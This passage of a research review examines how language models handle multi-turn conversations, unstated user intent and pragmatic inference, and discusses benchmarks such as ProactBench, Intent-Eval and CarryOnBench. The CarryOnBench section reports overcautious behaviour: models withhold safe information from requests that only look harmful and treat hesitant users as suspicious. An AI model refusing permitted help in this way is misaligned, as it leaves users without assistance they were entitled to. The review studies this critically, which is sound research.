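The researchers divided 31 instructions into one to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable with only two pieces, and the researchers conclude that adding more matters little. This seems a bit too strong for GPT-4o, whose unreliability rose from 19 points with one piece to 49 with two and 71 with eight.

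### Why models do worse

Laban and colleagues put much of the blame on premature answers. Models fill in missing details with guesses, offer a complete solution, and then rely on it too heavily when new details arrive. On the programming and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the problems that models answer early may also be harder. Even correct programs were 27% longer when they came out of a conversation, which also suggests that models build on old attempts instead of starting again.

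Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the earlier conversation hurts performance. After giving the last piece of the task, the user told the model that its previous solutions were wrong and repeated every requirement in one list. GPT-4o's score on four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when given the same list in a new conversation. Missing information can't explain the remaining gap of 14 points, because the list contained everything the model needed. Something in the earlier turns, probably the model's own failed answers, was still lowering its score.

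#### Ambiguity between user and model

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They think it is sensible for a model to give a provisional answer, because developers train models to be helpful and users get tired of questions. They attribute the problem to users writing short, incomplete messages that could mean several things, which the model interprets as an average user would have meant them. For example, the model may take a new detail as a sign that the user accepts its last answer, when the user is correcting that answer.

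Their proposed solution is a *mediator*, a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. It follows rules that another model derived from pairs of failed conversations and successful single messages. Liu and colleagues tested it on four of the original tasks, with the pieces in a logical order:

| Model | Full instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
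|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

GPT-5.2 lost more than the much older GPT-4o-mini, so greater ability didn't prevent the loss. GPT-5.2's full-instruction scores on the four tasks average 91%, slightly below the reported figure. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem, because a tool that stored facts from the conversation and retrieved them when needed raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only three points.

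The mediator's success doesn't settle the argument, though. The model that finally does the task receives the rewritten request but not the conversation, which contains the earlier wrong answers. The mediator even learned a rule to ignore what the AI said. Laban and colleagues would also predict an improvement from this, since they advise users to collect their requirements and start a new chat.

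Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models or better training alone can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to resolve the ambiguity. That information is missing halfway through the snowball problem, but by the last turn the user has supplied every number.

#### Training models to wait

If premature answers are the cause, training a model to wait until it has enough information should help. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (Li, 2026) describes training that rewards a model for correct answers and for declining to answer when it lacks information. The score on Laban and colleagues' tasks rose from 62.6% to 75.1%.

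Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, came closer to closing the gap. They argue that the model already has the ability and that its behaviour is at fault, since it can solve the same problem when given it in one message. Their training has two stages. The model first learns from example conversations to wait or ask for a missing detail, and to answer once it has everything. It then learns from a copy of itself. The copy sees all the pieces in a single message, while the model goes through the conversation and writes its own replies. Training adjusts the model so that the probabilities it gives to each word of the final answer match the copy's.

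They tried this on five fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On maths problems given in pieces, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of the scores that the original models had achieved with the pieces joined in one message. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, went from 44.7% to 71.7%, and its original score on the joined pieces was 71.5%. Training improved the smallest model's score on problems given in pieces but lowered its score on the joined pieces from 60.2% to 52.6%. With a little extra training, the models also recovered most of their losses on database queries and tool calls.

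This is evidence against the claim that training can't close the gap, at least on these tasks. It also suggests that premature answers are only part of the explanation. Training Llama-3.1-8B to wait or ask raised its score from 44.7% to 55.6%, less than half of the total improvement. The rest came from the self-teaching stage, which worked much better when the model trained on conversations containing its own replies (71.7%) than on ones with replies prepared in advance (60.0%). Apparently a model has to learn both when to hold off answering and how to answer well after the kind of conversation it tends to produce.

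Liu and colleagues still have a point about the earlier turns. In these tests, waiting always helps because the simulated user always supplies the missing information. A real user who asks how long the snowballs will take may want a rough answer now and never mention the melting. Chen, Wu and Leskovec acknowledge that their simulated user is cooperative and doesn't change its mind, but they also tried a version in which the user gave false values and corrected them later. The trained Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as before.

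### Newer models and stricter controls

Laban and colleagues' paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2026. The award committee discussed the age of the models but considered the conclusions still relevant (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). Two later benchmarks include newer models and are designed to identify more precisely what goes wrong.

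#### TurnWise: complete requests after earlier turns

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which every user message is a complete request, so no information is missing. Each conversation has up to eight user messages on related topics, and the last one comes from an existing single-prompt test. Another model wrote the earlier replies, which are fixed, so no tested model has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. An LLM judge compares the tested model's final reply with its reply to the last request alone. If the earlier turns make no difference, the reply from the conversation should win about half the time.

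The reply written after earlier turns won 40.2% of the time for GPT-5 Chat, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. The win rate was below 50% for nine of the ten models, and the lowest was 34.0%. Earlier turns seem to make replies slightly worse even when the last message is complete.

These percentages show how often the judge preferred one reply, but not by how much. Graf and colleagues also compared each model's replies with GPT-4's reply to the request alone. By this measure, seven of the ten models scored within 2.5 points of their usual single-prompt result, although GPT-5 Chat lost five points. That loss is small compared with those in the sharding experiments. Some of it may not reflect worse replies for the user, because a good reply late in a conversation can leave out what someone has already explained, and a judge may prefer the fuller version.

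#### Intent-Eval: changes that the user accepts or rejects

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses sharded instructions, but adds users who reconsider. Its benchmark, Intent-Eval, takes 414 tasks from Laban and colleagues' collection. In one, a customer wants to know the total for four bags, which is $300. Partway through, the user suggests buying two bags instead, then either drops the idea, which leaves the answer at $300, or adopts it, which changes the answer to $150. In another version, the user asks two questions to clarify the number of bags without suggesting a change. Only the final reply is scored, so a model gets no credit for a lucky guess earlier in the conversation.

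The averages below are for eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| What the user does | Everything in one message | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| States the task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Also asks for clarification | not tested | 51.0% |
| Suggests a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |
| Suggests a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |

Spreading the task over several turns causes by far the largest loss, 36 points. Clarification that changes nothing accounts for about four more.

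Chen, Chen and colleagues put more emphasis on the suggested changes. They say models confuse what a user has mentioned with what is still in effect. When a model solved the ordinary version but failed after a rejected suggestion, its answer contained the rejected content about 60% of the time. But a rejected suggestion lowers average accuracy by about 7.5 points in a single message and by 8.1 points in conversation. Models seem to have about the same trouble with rejected suggestions in both formats, so a single-prompt test could detect most of this weakness. Repetition makes it worse. In four models, four rejected suggestions in a row lowered accuracy by about 21 points, compared with eight for four rounds of clarification.

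The average loss is large, but losses differ greatly between tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 99% of the programming tasks both in one message and over several turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell only from 96% in one message to 93% over several turns. On database queries, Gemini's score fell from 99% to 42% and GPT's from 94% to 43%.

Five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks in conversation. Their abilities differ considerably, so skill alone probably doesn't explain such similar results. The models may share a habit that the scoring penalises, such as returning more columns than the user asked for. Models can do better on these tasks in conversation, since Chen, Chen and colleagues raised one of the five from 42% to 64% by training it in much the same way as *Found in Conversation*. Scoring rules do affect results in the tool-calling task. Chen, Wu and Leskovec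 noticed that its checker rejected some correct answers because of their format, and that training fixed this along with the real mistakes. Until someone examines the individual failed answers, the 36 points are best taken as the loss on these particular tests, which may be larger than the loss a user would notice.

### Explicit requirements and implied corrections

Laban and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test rather than a measurement of ordinary conversation. They believe it underestimates the problem, because real users get frustrated, misunderstand terms and sometimes never supply the missing fact. But real users can also help more than the simulator does, and they don't usually divide a request into such small pieces. Someone who hears "three hours" may well reply that the model has forgotten the melting. The experiment could therefore either underestimate or overestimate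 the problem.

The more important limit for studying implied meaning is that these users say what they want. "Two melt every 15 minutes" is stated outright, and a model that ignores it has failed to update a calculation. Leo's "I have an exam tomorrow" is a refusal that Maya has to infer. A model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other, so a 39% loss on sharded instructions doesn't predict how often it would miss Leo's refusal. Measuring that requires tests in which users leave their needs or wishes unstated.

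Sharded conversations come close to implicature when the user implies a correction by adding a fact. Suppose the model has just said that Jay needs three hours, and the user replies only that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Most people would take this to mean that the answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues' mediator learned to assume in such cases that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. An evaluator could test whether a model recognizes the correction by giving it the same conversation twice, once with only the fact about melting and once with "No, that's wrong" in front of it. If the model recalculated only in the second case, it would have understood the fact but missed the implied correction in the first.

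## Planting hints in a conversation and scoring the response

To test whether a model notices hints, an evaluator has to imply a need in the conversation and decide beforehand which replies would show that the model noticed it. The ProactBench benchmark uses a fixed procedure for both steps.

### From a hidden goal to a scored reply

The procedure starts with something the user wants but won't say. In one of the scenarios that Harfi and colleagues describe, a shop worker asks for help turning eight weeks of figures on cash, voided sales and waste into a one-page summary. The hidden goal is to prepare for a meeting at which the worker will ask the manager for more responsibility. Three details point towards this goal:

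- The manager has scheduled a 15-minute meeting after closing next Wednesday.
- The worker keeps weekly notes on till problems, training and waste.
- The records show almost no missing cash, and several shifts on which the worker dealt with till problems without calling the manager.

None of these details reveals much alone, but together they suggest that the summary is meant to support a request.

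A language model writes the scenario and expands it into a plan that sets out when each detail should come up and when to score the tested model. The *planner* follows this plan to decide what the user should reveal next, and the *user agent*, a kind of user simulator, turns that decision into a natural message. The planner chooses which replies to score before the tested model answers, and writes a rubric for each that defines a pass, partial credit and a fail. A judge applies the rubric afterwards.

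Each role works under a restriction meant to prevent a particular error:

| Role | What it works from | Restriction | Error this prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Persona, scenario, plan and conversation | Isn't told the user's style of speaking | Rubrics that reward matching the user's tone |
| User agent | Persona, style of speaking and the planner's instructions | Gives at most one main detail per message | A message with all the clues in it, which leaves little to notice |
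| Tested model | The conversation | Doesn't see the scenario, plan or rubric | Playing to the test, or using facts the user hasn't mentioned |
| Judge | Conversation, rubric and reply | Isn't told the persona or style | Credit for tone instead of content |

The planner's restriction is weaker than it looks, because the planner could probably guess the user's style from the plan. The model that wrote the plan knew the style, which it needed because a terse user reveals less in each message.

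In the coordinator example, the rubric scores whether the model recognizes two problems the user hasn't raised: nobody is responsible for the unfinished drainage and coordination notes, and the schedule may slip. Qwen3.5-397B passed. It suggested marking the drawings as preliminary, keeping a log of known issues and warning the client that the next stage might need more time. GPT-5.5 received partial credit because it suggested a log for the unfinished items but otherwise mostly supplied the checklist the user had asked for. Some users would be happy with that answer, but full credit requires the inference the planner intended.

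### Rules for planting a hint

Harfi and colleagues require that neither the opening request nor the details name the hidden goal. At least one detail must come from a different part of the user's life than the goal, and the whole story must be plausible. The plan must include scored replies near the beginning, middle and end of the conversation, but never two in a row.

A planted hint can also be so obscure that missing it is weak evidence about the model's ability. Harfi and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether the details were sufficient to infer the goal. Gemini comes from a different company than the model that wrote the plans. It also checked that the rubrics were clear and that the plan didn't give the goal away in advance. It approved 210 of 250 plans, and 198 of these became finished conversations. Plans about travel and cooking failed more often because they tended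 to depend on current information that the tested model couldn't look up.

Timing matters too, since a need may become predictable only after the user has said something else. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) describes ProActEval, a set of 200 scenarios. Each scenario lists the user's needs in order and marks the point after which a later need becomes reasonably predictable. The assistant can't see these markers, but the evaluator uses them to decide when early help should save the user effort. A model is therefore less likely to lose points for failing to guess something that nobody could have known yet.

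A model can give a good reply without using the hint, even when the hint is well placed. For example, a model that warns about delays in every design review would pass much of the coordinator item without using the hint about the coordinator's absence. ProactBench's rubrics discourage this by requiring a link to something the user disclosed. Rerunning the conversation with the coordinator at work all week would be a more direct check. If the warning about who is responsible still appeared, the hint probably didn't cause it.

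### Results for three kinds of help

The 198 conversations contain 624 scored points, about three per conversation. They come from only 25 scenarios, each written for ten styles of speaking, so the results cover fewer distinct situations than conversations. The published margins of error treat the scored points as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

At 201 of the scored points, the model has to infer a need from one detail, as in the coordinator example. Another 232 require it to combine several details. For example, a user who is planning food for a two-night road trip later mentions ripe tomatoes that need to be used soon. A reply passes if it connects the two and points out that the tomatoes won't last until the user gets home.

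The other 191 come after the user has signalled that the task is done. In one conversation, a user who has been preparing an art installation writes that the paperwork is final and the next job is to load the hatchback after work. GPT-5.5 passed by offering a packing list based on the earlier discussion, including the projector, extension cord and gaffer tape. Qwen3.5-397B failed because it only praised the plan, wished the user luck and offered help if anything changed. A reply at this stage must add something useful and tie it to an earlier detail, so a general offer of help always fails.

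These are the pass rates for seven of the 16 models, which Harfi and colleagues tested in April 2026:

| Model | One detail | Several details | After the task is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4% | 64.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 18.5% | 8.9% |
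| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4% | 6.5% | 4.2% |

GPT-5.5 did best on the points after completion, passing 37.2% of them, while 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20%. Harfi and colleagues sorted 1,079 of the failures, from eight models, by type. In 45% of them the model repeated or summarised the finished work, and in 44% it gave a polite sign-off that added nothing new. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause, because 15 of the 16 models showed no clear fall in scores when the relevant detail had come up longer ago.

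### Do ordinary benchmarks predict these scores?

Harfi and colleagues compared the pass rates with the same models' results on six standard benchmarks: graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), competition maths (AIME), following instructions (IFEval), programming (LiveCodeBench) and repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified). A correlation of 1 means that models' scores on one test rise exactly in line with those on the other, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

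The average correlation with the six benchmarks was 0.80 for inference from one detail and 0.86 for inference from several. The benchmarks correlate with each other at about 0.83 on average, so drawing inferences from planted details looks much like another test of general ability. This is evidence against the claim that ordinary benchmarks miss the skill. Science and programming scores alone would have predicted fairly well which models noticed more of what users left unsaid, but not how often they noticed it, because a correlation reflects only the models' relative standing.

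Ordinary benchmarks seem to miss something about help after completion, which had an average correlation with them of only 0.51. That means the scores share about a quarter of their variation (the correlation squared), compared with 64% and 74% for the other two kinds of help. Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.5 on LiveCodeBench and comes within four points of it on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, yet its pass rate after completion is a fifth of GPT-5.5's.

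How much they miss is hard to estimate from 16 models. Most scores are bunched near the bottom of the scale, with GPT-5.5 far ahead, and one outlier can shift a correlation considerably. Three of the six correlations were statistically significant at first, but none remained so after a strict correction for 36 comparisons. Harfi and colleagues take this as support for the view that help after completion is a separate signal. But failing to establish a correlation with so few models doesn't show that there isn't one, and the 95% interval for the average correlation, from 0.29 to 0.71, excludes zero.

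None of the six comparison benchmarks tests implied meaning. Comparing ProactBench with DRInQ or PILAPS would be more informative, because a conversational test of hints might replace those single-prompt tests. The study shows that most of ProactBench ranks models much as science and programming tests do. The exception is the part that tests what models do when a user is ready to leave.

### Changing the judge and the conversations

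GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics and also judged the replies, which could have favoured GPT-5.5. Harfi and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 rejudge seven models' replies in 50 of the conversations. GPT-5.5 still came first for help after completion, but its lead over the next model, counting partial credit, shrank from 25.5 points to 8.2 with Claude as judge and 5.0 with Kimi. Qwen3.5-397B overtook GPT-5.5 on the overall score under both new judges.

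GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 each received their highest overall score from the judge made by their own company. The three judges were about equally strict on average, so this looks like a modest preference for familiar writing. All three judges used GPT-5.4's rubrics, so the comparison can't detect any advantage that came from the rubrics themselves.

People agreed reasonably well with the original judge, GPT-5.4. On 45 replies that at least three people had rated, the majority of raters gave the same label as the judge on 29 and the opposite label on only three, all of which the raters passed and the judge failed. People passed 25 of the 45 replies and the judge passed 18, so the published pass rates may be slightly too low.

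The remaining check is whether the results depend on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which helped to produce the fixed conversation histories that every model continues. Harfi and colleagues ran 20 of the plans again with GPT-5.5 in that role and rescored the other models. Of the 11 models with both sets of scores, nine scored higher overall in the new conversations. The two overall rankings had a correlation of 0.80, but the rankings for help after completion had a correlation of only 0.59, and Qwen3.5-9B dropped from first to fourth on that measure. The order of the models below GPT-5.5 on help after completion is therefore quite uncertain.

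### When extra help is unwelcome

A user who writes that the paperwork is final may also be implying that the conversation is over. If so, a short goodbye is a correct response to the hint, but ProactBench marks it as a failure.

Harfi and colleagues tested whether people prefer the extra help. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rubric for each point after completion and had it write a new reply. Eight people compared new replies with the originals without knowing which was which. They preferred the new reply in 80% of the 144 comparisons that weren't ties, and in 70% of those where the original had already passed. The model could evidently give this kind of help when told what to aim for, so its usual failure to do so is at least partly due to its default behavior.

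The study is weaker evidence that users want the help. Raters had to choose the "more helpful and proactive" reply, so even those who dislike initiative had a reason to pick the one that showed more of it. They were also judging other people's conversations, so they weren't in the position of a user who has just finished a job and wants to stop for the day. The study tested only one model and one kind of help.

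Research on other assistants gives some support to the objection. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 working adults to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions the participant asked a colleague or ChatGPT for help, and in others the help came without a request. Unrequested help made people feel that their competence was in question, which made them less willing to accept it. In a second experiment with 571 people, it made no significant difference whether the AI offered help and waited for an answer or went ahead without waiting. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten people who played a game with an AI helper complained that it interrupted them, although they rarely objected to the advice itself. A participant in *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) appreciated suggestions about phrasing but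 felt that unrequested ideas about themes invaded "my territory".

Most of this evidence is about interruptions. ProactBench's user has just sent a message and expects some reply, so an extra sentence about packing the car is less intrusive than a message that interrupts work. Other studies also suggest that how help is offered matters. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes an assistant that waited until people had scrolled through about 20 items before suggesting changes to their feed, and changed nothing until they clicked. Users rated its initiative 5.61 out of 7 for acceptability and felt about as much in control as when they started the chat themselves. Participants in *ProAgent* (2025) preferred concrete information, such as arrival times and price comparisons, to questions about whether they needed help, which supports ProactBench's rule against general offers.

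The objection still identifies a gap in the scoring. ProactBench never rewards a model for leaving something out, so a model that added a suggestion to every reply would lose no points as long as each was relevant. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants in physical settings, includes sessions in which speaking counts as a false intervention and silence earns full marks. A conversational test could do the same with users who only want to say goodbye. Harfi and colleagues themselves warn against training models to maximise the score for help after completion, since this could produce models that offer unwanted advice.

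### Asking the model to name an unspoken intent

An evaluator can also ask the model directly what the user wants but hasn't said. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this during a live conversation in *Enjoy Your Talk*. Their benchmark, EYT-Bench, gives the tested model each user message twice, once with a prompt to label the user's stated intent, unspoken intent and emotion, and once with a prompt to reply. Because the prompts are separate, the labelling question can't alert the model to the hint before it replies. The eight possible unspoken intents include seeking validation, stress relief and building connection.

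Gemini 3.1 Pro plays the user and records the correct labels with each message. It also rates the replies for qualities such as empathy and judges at the end whether the model helped the user reach a preset goal. Gong and colleagues ran 17 models through 200 conversations each, half with users based on short demographic profiles and half with users based on longer descriptions drawn from real chats.

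With the longer descriptions, accuracy on unspoken intent ranged from 8% for Seed-2.0-Lite to 80% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while empathy scores ranged only from 56 to 73 out of 100. Switching on reasoning raised Gemma-4-31B's accuracy from 30% to 77% but barely changed its empathy score. Gong and colleagues conclude that the leading models can be told apart by how well they track intent, but no longer by judges' impressions of a conversation.

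There are good reasons to doubt that the labels measure understanding so cleanly:

- Three models scored below the 12.5% that random guessing would give.
- Several models did about equally well on all three labels, although one has eight options, one twelve and one fifteen. Seed-2.0-Lite, for instance, scored between 8% and 9% on each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro between 75% and 80%. Trouble with the required answer format could produce this pattern.
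- The labelling prompt printed in the paper omits one of the eight unspoken intents and uses a different list of emotions from the one used for scoring.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro matched only 47% of the labels when it was the tested model, although the same model had written the messages and chosen the labels.

The last result suggests that the messages often don't contain enough information to determine the label. Gong and colleagues' small study with human raters checked the judge's scores but not the labels, so there is no human score for comparison.

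Labelling accuracy also had little to do with whether users reached their goals. Seed-2.0-Lite labelled only 8% of unspoken intents correctly but helped the user reach the goal in 89% of conversations, according to the judge. GPT-5.5 labelled 48% correctly but succeeded in only 53% of conversations. Perhaps a model can respond well to a need it can't name, as people often do. The goals may also have been easy to reach, or the labels may have been poor. In any case, this kind of labelling isn't a good substitute for scoring the reply.

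### Updating when the user explains

A model can also misread a user by assuming bad intentions. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recover from this mistake. Its benchmark, CarryOnBench, contains 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media and later explains that the question is for a marketing course.

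The researchers built 5,970 conversations of four to twelve messages from these requests and ran 14 models on them. Each of the user's follow-ups is one of seven types, chosen in advance, and a language model only supplies the wording, much as in TurnFlow. Three types clarify the purpose: explaining it, asking again with the purpose included, or turning to a related question. Two push back or rephrase the request without adding anything, and the last two are fillers such as "Okay" and "Hmm".

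For each request, Zheng and colleagues prepared a checklist of about 18 pieces of safe information that would serve the innocent purpose. They then measured how much of it a model provided:

| Condition | Average of 14 models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| First reply, purpose not stated | 24% | 11–38% |
| One reply, purpose stated in the same message | 53% | 25–72% |
| Whole conversation, purpose never clarified | 35% | 15–50% |
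| Whole conversation, purpose clarified | 60% | 37–75% |

The increase from 24% to 53% shows that models had much of the information but left it out because the user's intent was unclear. Clarification in conversation also raises the total, from 35% to 60% over conversations of similar length.

The scoring doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' further claim that a conversation can be better than stating the purpose at the start. They base the claim on 13 of the 14 models covering more of the checklist in conversation. But a conversation gets credit for any item that appears in any of its two to six replies, while a model told the purpose at the start has only one reply. In the clarified conversations, individual replies after the first covered only about 32% of the checklist, well below 53%, although some of them answered narrower questions. A fair comparison would give the model told the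 purpose at the start the same number of replies.

Extra replies also give a model more chances to say something harmful, and the share of conversations with a harmful reply rose for every model. It rose from 8% to 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B. All the models gave the same number of replies, so the difference between these two increases must have another cause.

The effects of the individual moves are the most informative results about implied meaning. After the user said "Okay" or "Hmm", replies covered about 15 or 16 percentage points less of the checklist than the model's average. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models treat a hesitant user as suspicious, but the simpler explanation is that a user who says "Okay" isn't asking for anything.

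When the user explains the purpose of the request, they don't ask for anything either. Zheng and colleagues told the simulator not to repeat the original question, so a user who mentions a marketing course only implies that the request still stands. Replies to this move covered 16.4 points more than average, slightly better than the 14.9 points when the user asked again outright. Models that had first treated the request as a threat apparently had little trouble inferring that the user still wanted an answer.

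## How steering prompts change the result

An evaluator can change a model's score without touching the hint, just by adding a sentence or two around it. Suppose a model has to deal with Leo's "I have an exam tomorrow," and the evaluator adds one of these:

- "Answer yes or no." This fixes the format of the answer.
- "Consider what Leo means beyond his literal words." This suggests a way of reading.
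- "Leo always eats out the night before an exam." This supplies context that changes what his reply means.
- "If a friend seems to be declining, suggest another day." This licenses the model to act on the hint, which matters when it plays Maya.

A model may score higher with a steering prompt, but that doesn't always mean it has understood the implied meaning better. Real prompts often combine several kinds of steering, which makes the results harder to interpret.

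### Asking for yes or no

Adding four words to a prompt raised one model's score from about 1% to about 80%. Korde and Resnik found this while repeating the yes-or-no test by Ruis and colleagues, which puts each exchange into six templates. Three of the templates began "Finish the following text:", and some models finished it with something other than yes or no. The researchers changed the wording to "Finish the following text with yes or no:". Cohere's Command R+ then averaged 79.8% over the six templates, compared with 60.2% for an older Cohere model in the original study. They could easily have attributed this difference to a better model, but the prompt wording had changed too.

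Instead, they also tried Command R+ with the original wording:

| Template | Correct, original wording | Usable answers, original wording | Correct, with "yes or no" | Usable answers, with "yes or no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 79.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 78.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 80.3% | 100% |

Scores were this low because, on each template, at most 15 of the 600 replies contained a usable yes or no, and all the others counted as wrong. Misunderstanding can't explain the scores, since random guessing would get about half the items right. The four extra words made every reply usable. They favour neither answer and contain no information about the exchanges, so they made the model's understanding measurable without improving it. On the other three templates, which already made the format clear, Command R+ scored between 72.0% and 85.5% without any change.

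A worked example in the prompt also helps models answer in the required format, though less reliably. With one example, Command R+ scored between 62.3% and 66.0% on the three original templates and about 78% on the reworded ones. Between 9% and 17% of its replies to the original templates were still unusable. If we count only the usable replies, its accuracy on the original templates was between 73% and 75%, which removes most of the gap with the reworded ones.

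Averaging over templates can hide this kind of failure. Without examples, Command R+ averages about 40% on the six original templates (the paper gives 50.8%), but its score on each template is far from that 40% average.

Many developers now let users force a model's output into a fixed structure, which guarantees a usable answer. Korde and Resnik tried this by having models fill in a single true-or-false field, but the field's name still affected the score. GPT-4o averaged 80.3% when the field was called "answer_is_yes" and 70.2% when it was called "implicature_value". The second name doesn't make clear what "true" means, so a model that understood Leo's refusal might write "true" because he had implied something.

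### Putting Grice in the prompt

Sato and colleagues wanted to improve the interpretation itself. They used 520 multiple-choice items from the same collection as PILAPS's purpose-written stories. The items cover irony, metaphor, indirect requests, deceit and replies that break one of Grice's maxims. In the two baseline conditions, the model either gave only its answer or reasoned step by step first. In the main conditions, the prompt summarized Grice's theory or Relevance Theory, and the model had to reason in line with it. Shorter versions only named the theory.

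The Grice summary raised all six models above both of their baseline scores. The largest gain over the better baseline was 9.6 percentage points, for Microsoft's phi-4. The Relevance Theory summary did about as well on most models but didn't help Llama-3.1-8B.

The gains varied by item type. GPT-4o got 69% of the irony items right when it gave only an answer, 86% when it reasoned step by step and 92% with the Grice summary, so most of the improvement came from step-by-step reasoning. On deceit items, the summary lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 82% to 72% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 77% to 66%. In one deceit item, Henry switches off the television, picks up a textbook and tells his mother that he has been reading. He wants her to take his answer at face value, so a prompt based on cooperation between speakers may be unhelpful for items like this.

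#### Irrelevant and invented theories

Reviewers of the paper wondered whether any impressive-sounding theory would have worked as well. Sato and colleagues therefore told the models to reason using theories unrelated to the task, such as graph theory. They also invented two theories of pragmatics, the study of meaning in context. Under Majoritarian Consensus Pragmatics, an expression means whatever most people take it to mean. Under Distance-Primacy Pragmatics, anything said within 50 centimetres of the listener is a command, and anything said from more than three metres away is a monologue.

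| Prompt | GPT-4o | phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 84.2% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 87.7% | 77.5% | 59.2% |
| Grice, summarised | 94.0% | 87.7% | 65.6% |
| Relevance Theory, summarised | 93.5% | 86.7% | 60.4% |
| Grice, named only | 90.2% | 79.6% | 63.5% |
| Graph theory, named only | 84.0% | 73.3% | 56.1% |
| Majoritarian theory, described | 86.7% | 80.7% | 57.8% |
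| Distance theory, described | 86.9% | 67.8% | 55.4% |
| Distance theory, named only | 90.0% | 80.4% | 58.7% |

No control prompt beat either full summary on any model, which is good evidence that the content of the summaries matters. The drop in phi-4's score when the prompt explained the distance rules also suggests that the model was trying to apply the theory it was given.

The evidence that just naming a theory helps is much weaker. GPT-4o got only one more item right out of 520 when the prompt named Grice than when it named the distance theory. Three of the six models did better with the invented name than with Grice's. The invented name may help because it contains the word "pragmatic", from which the model can infer that the task is about implied meaning. The majoritarian theory is also an imperfect control, because its central claim is reasonable advice for a test of what people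 ordinarily understand.

These controls don't rule out that models improved just by becoming more reluctant to pick the literal option. According to the Grice summary they were given, a listener who notices a mismatch will conclude that the speaker means "something more or different than the literal meaning." Sato and colleagues chose items with non-literal meanings, so avoiding the literal option could by itself raise a model's score. They could have tested this by giving the models only that advice, without any theory, and by including items where the literal reading is correct.

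### Asking what the speaker has in mind

PILAPS shows in more detail how such prompts change a model's mistakes. Cao and colleagues compared asking a question directly with first prompting the model to reason step by step (*chain-of-thought*) or to consider what the speaker thinks, feels or intends (*theory-of-mind*). With either steering prompt, the model writes down its reasoning, then receives the question again with that reasoning attached. The researchers switched off or minimised the built-in reasoning of models that have it, so the comparison doesn't show how those models would perform in normal use.

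| Items | Literal share of errors: direct question | Chain of thought | Theory of mind | Accuracy: direct question | Chain of thought | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, purpose-written | 79% | 80% | 73% | 73% | 75% | 76% |
| Chinese, purpose-written | 66% | 67% | 60% | 69% | 68% | 71% |
| English, television | 52% | 55% | 51% | 50% | 48% | 53% |
| Chinese, television | 47% | 51% | 46% | 48% | 49% | 54% |

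Theory-of-mind prompts reduced the share of errors that were literal readings in all four sets, and chain-of-thought prompts increased it. Step-by-step reasoning evidently doesn't help a model look past the literal meaning if the model reasons about the wrong thing.

On the purpose-written English items, the theory-of-mind prompts cut literal errors from roughly 21% of all answers to 17%, but other errors rose by almost one percentage point. In some cases, the models seem to have avoided the literal option but still chosen a wrong answer.

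The wording of the theory-of-mind prompt mattered too. Averaged over all models and tasks, accuracy was about 65.1% with the direct question. Two of the theory-of-mind wordings raised it to 66.8%. The third, which asked what the speaker thinks or wants "beyond the literal meaning of what is said," raised it to 68.5%. This larger gain may have come from steering the models away from an option that was wrong on nearly every task. By contrast, three wordings of the direct question scored within 0.3 points of each other.

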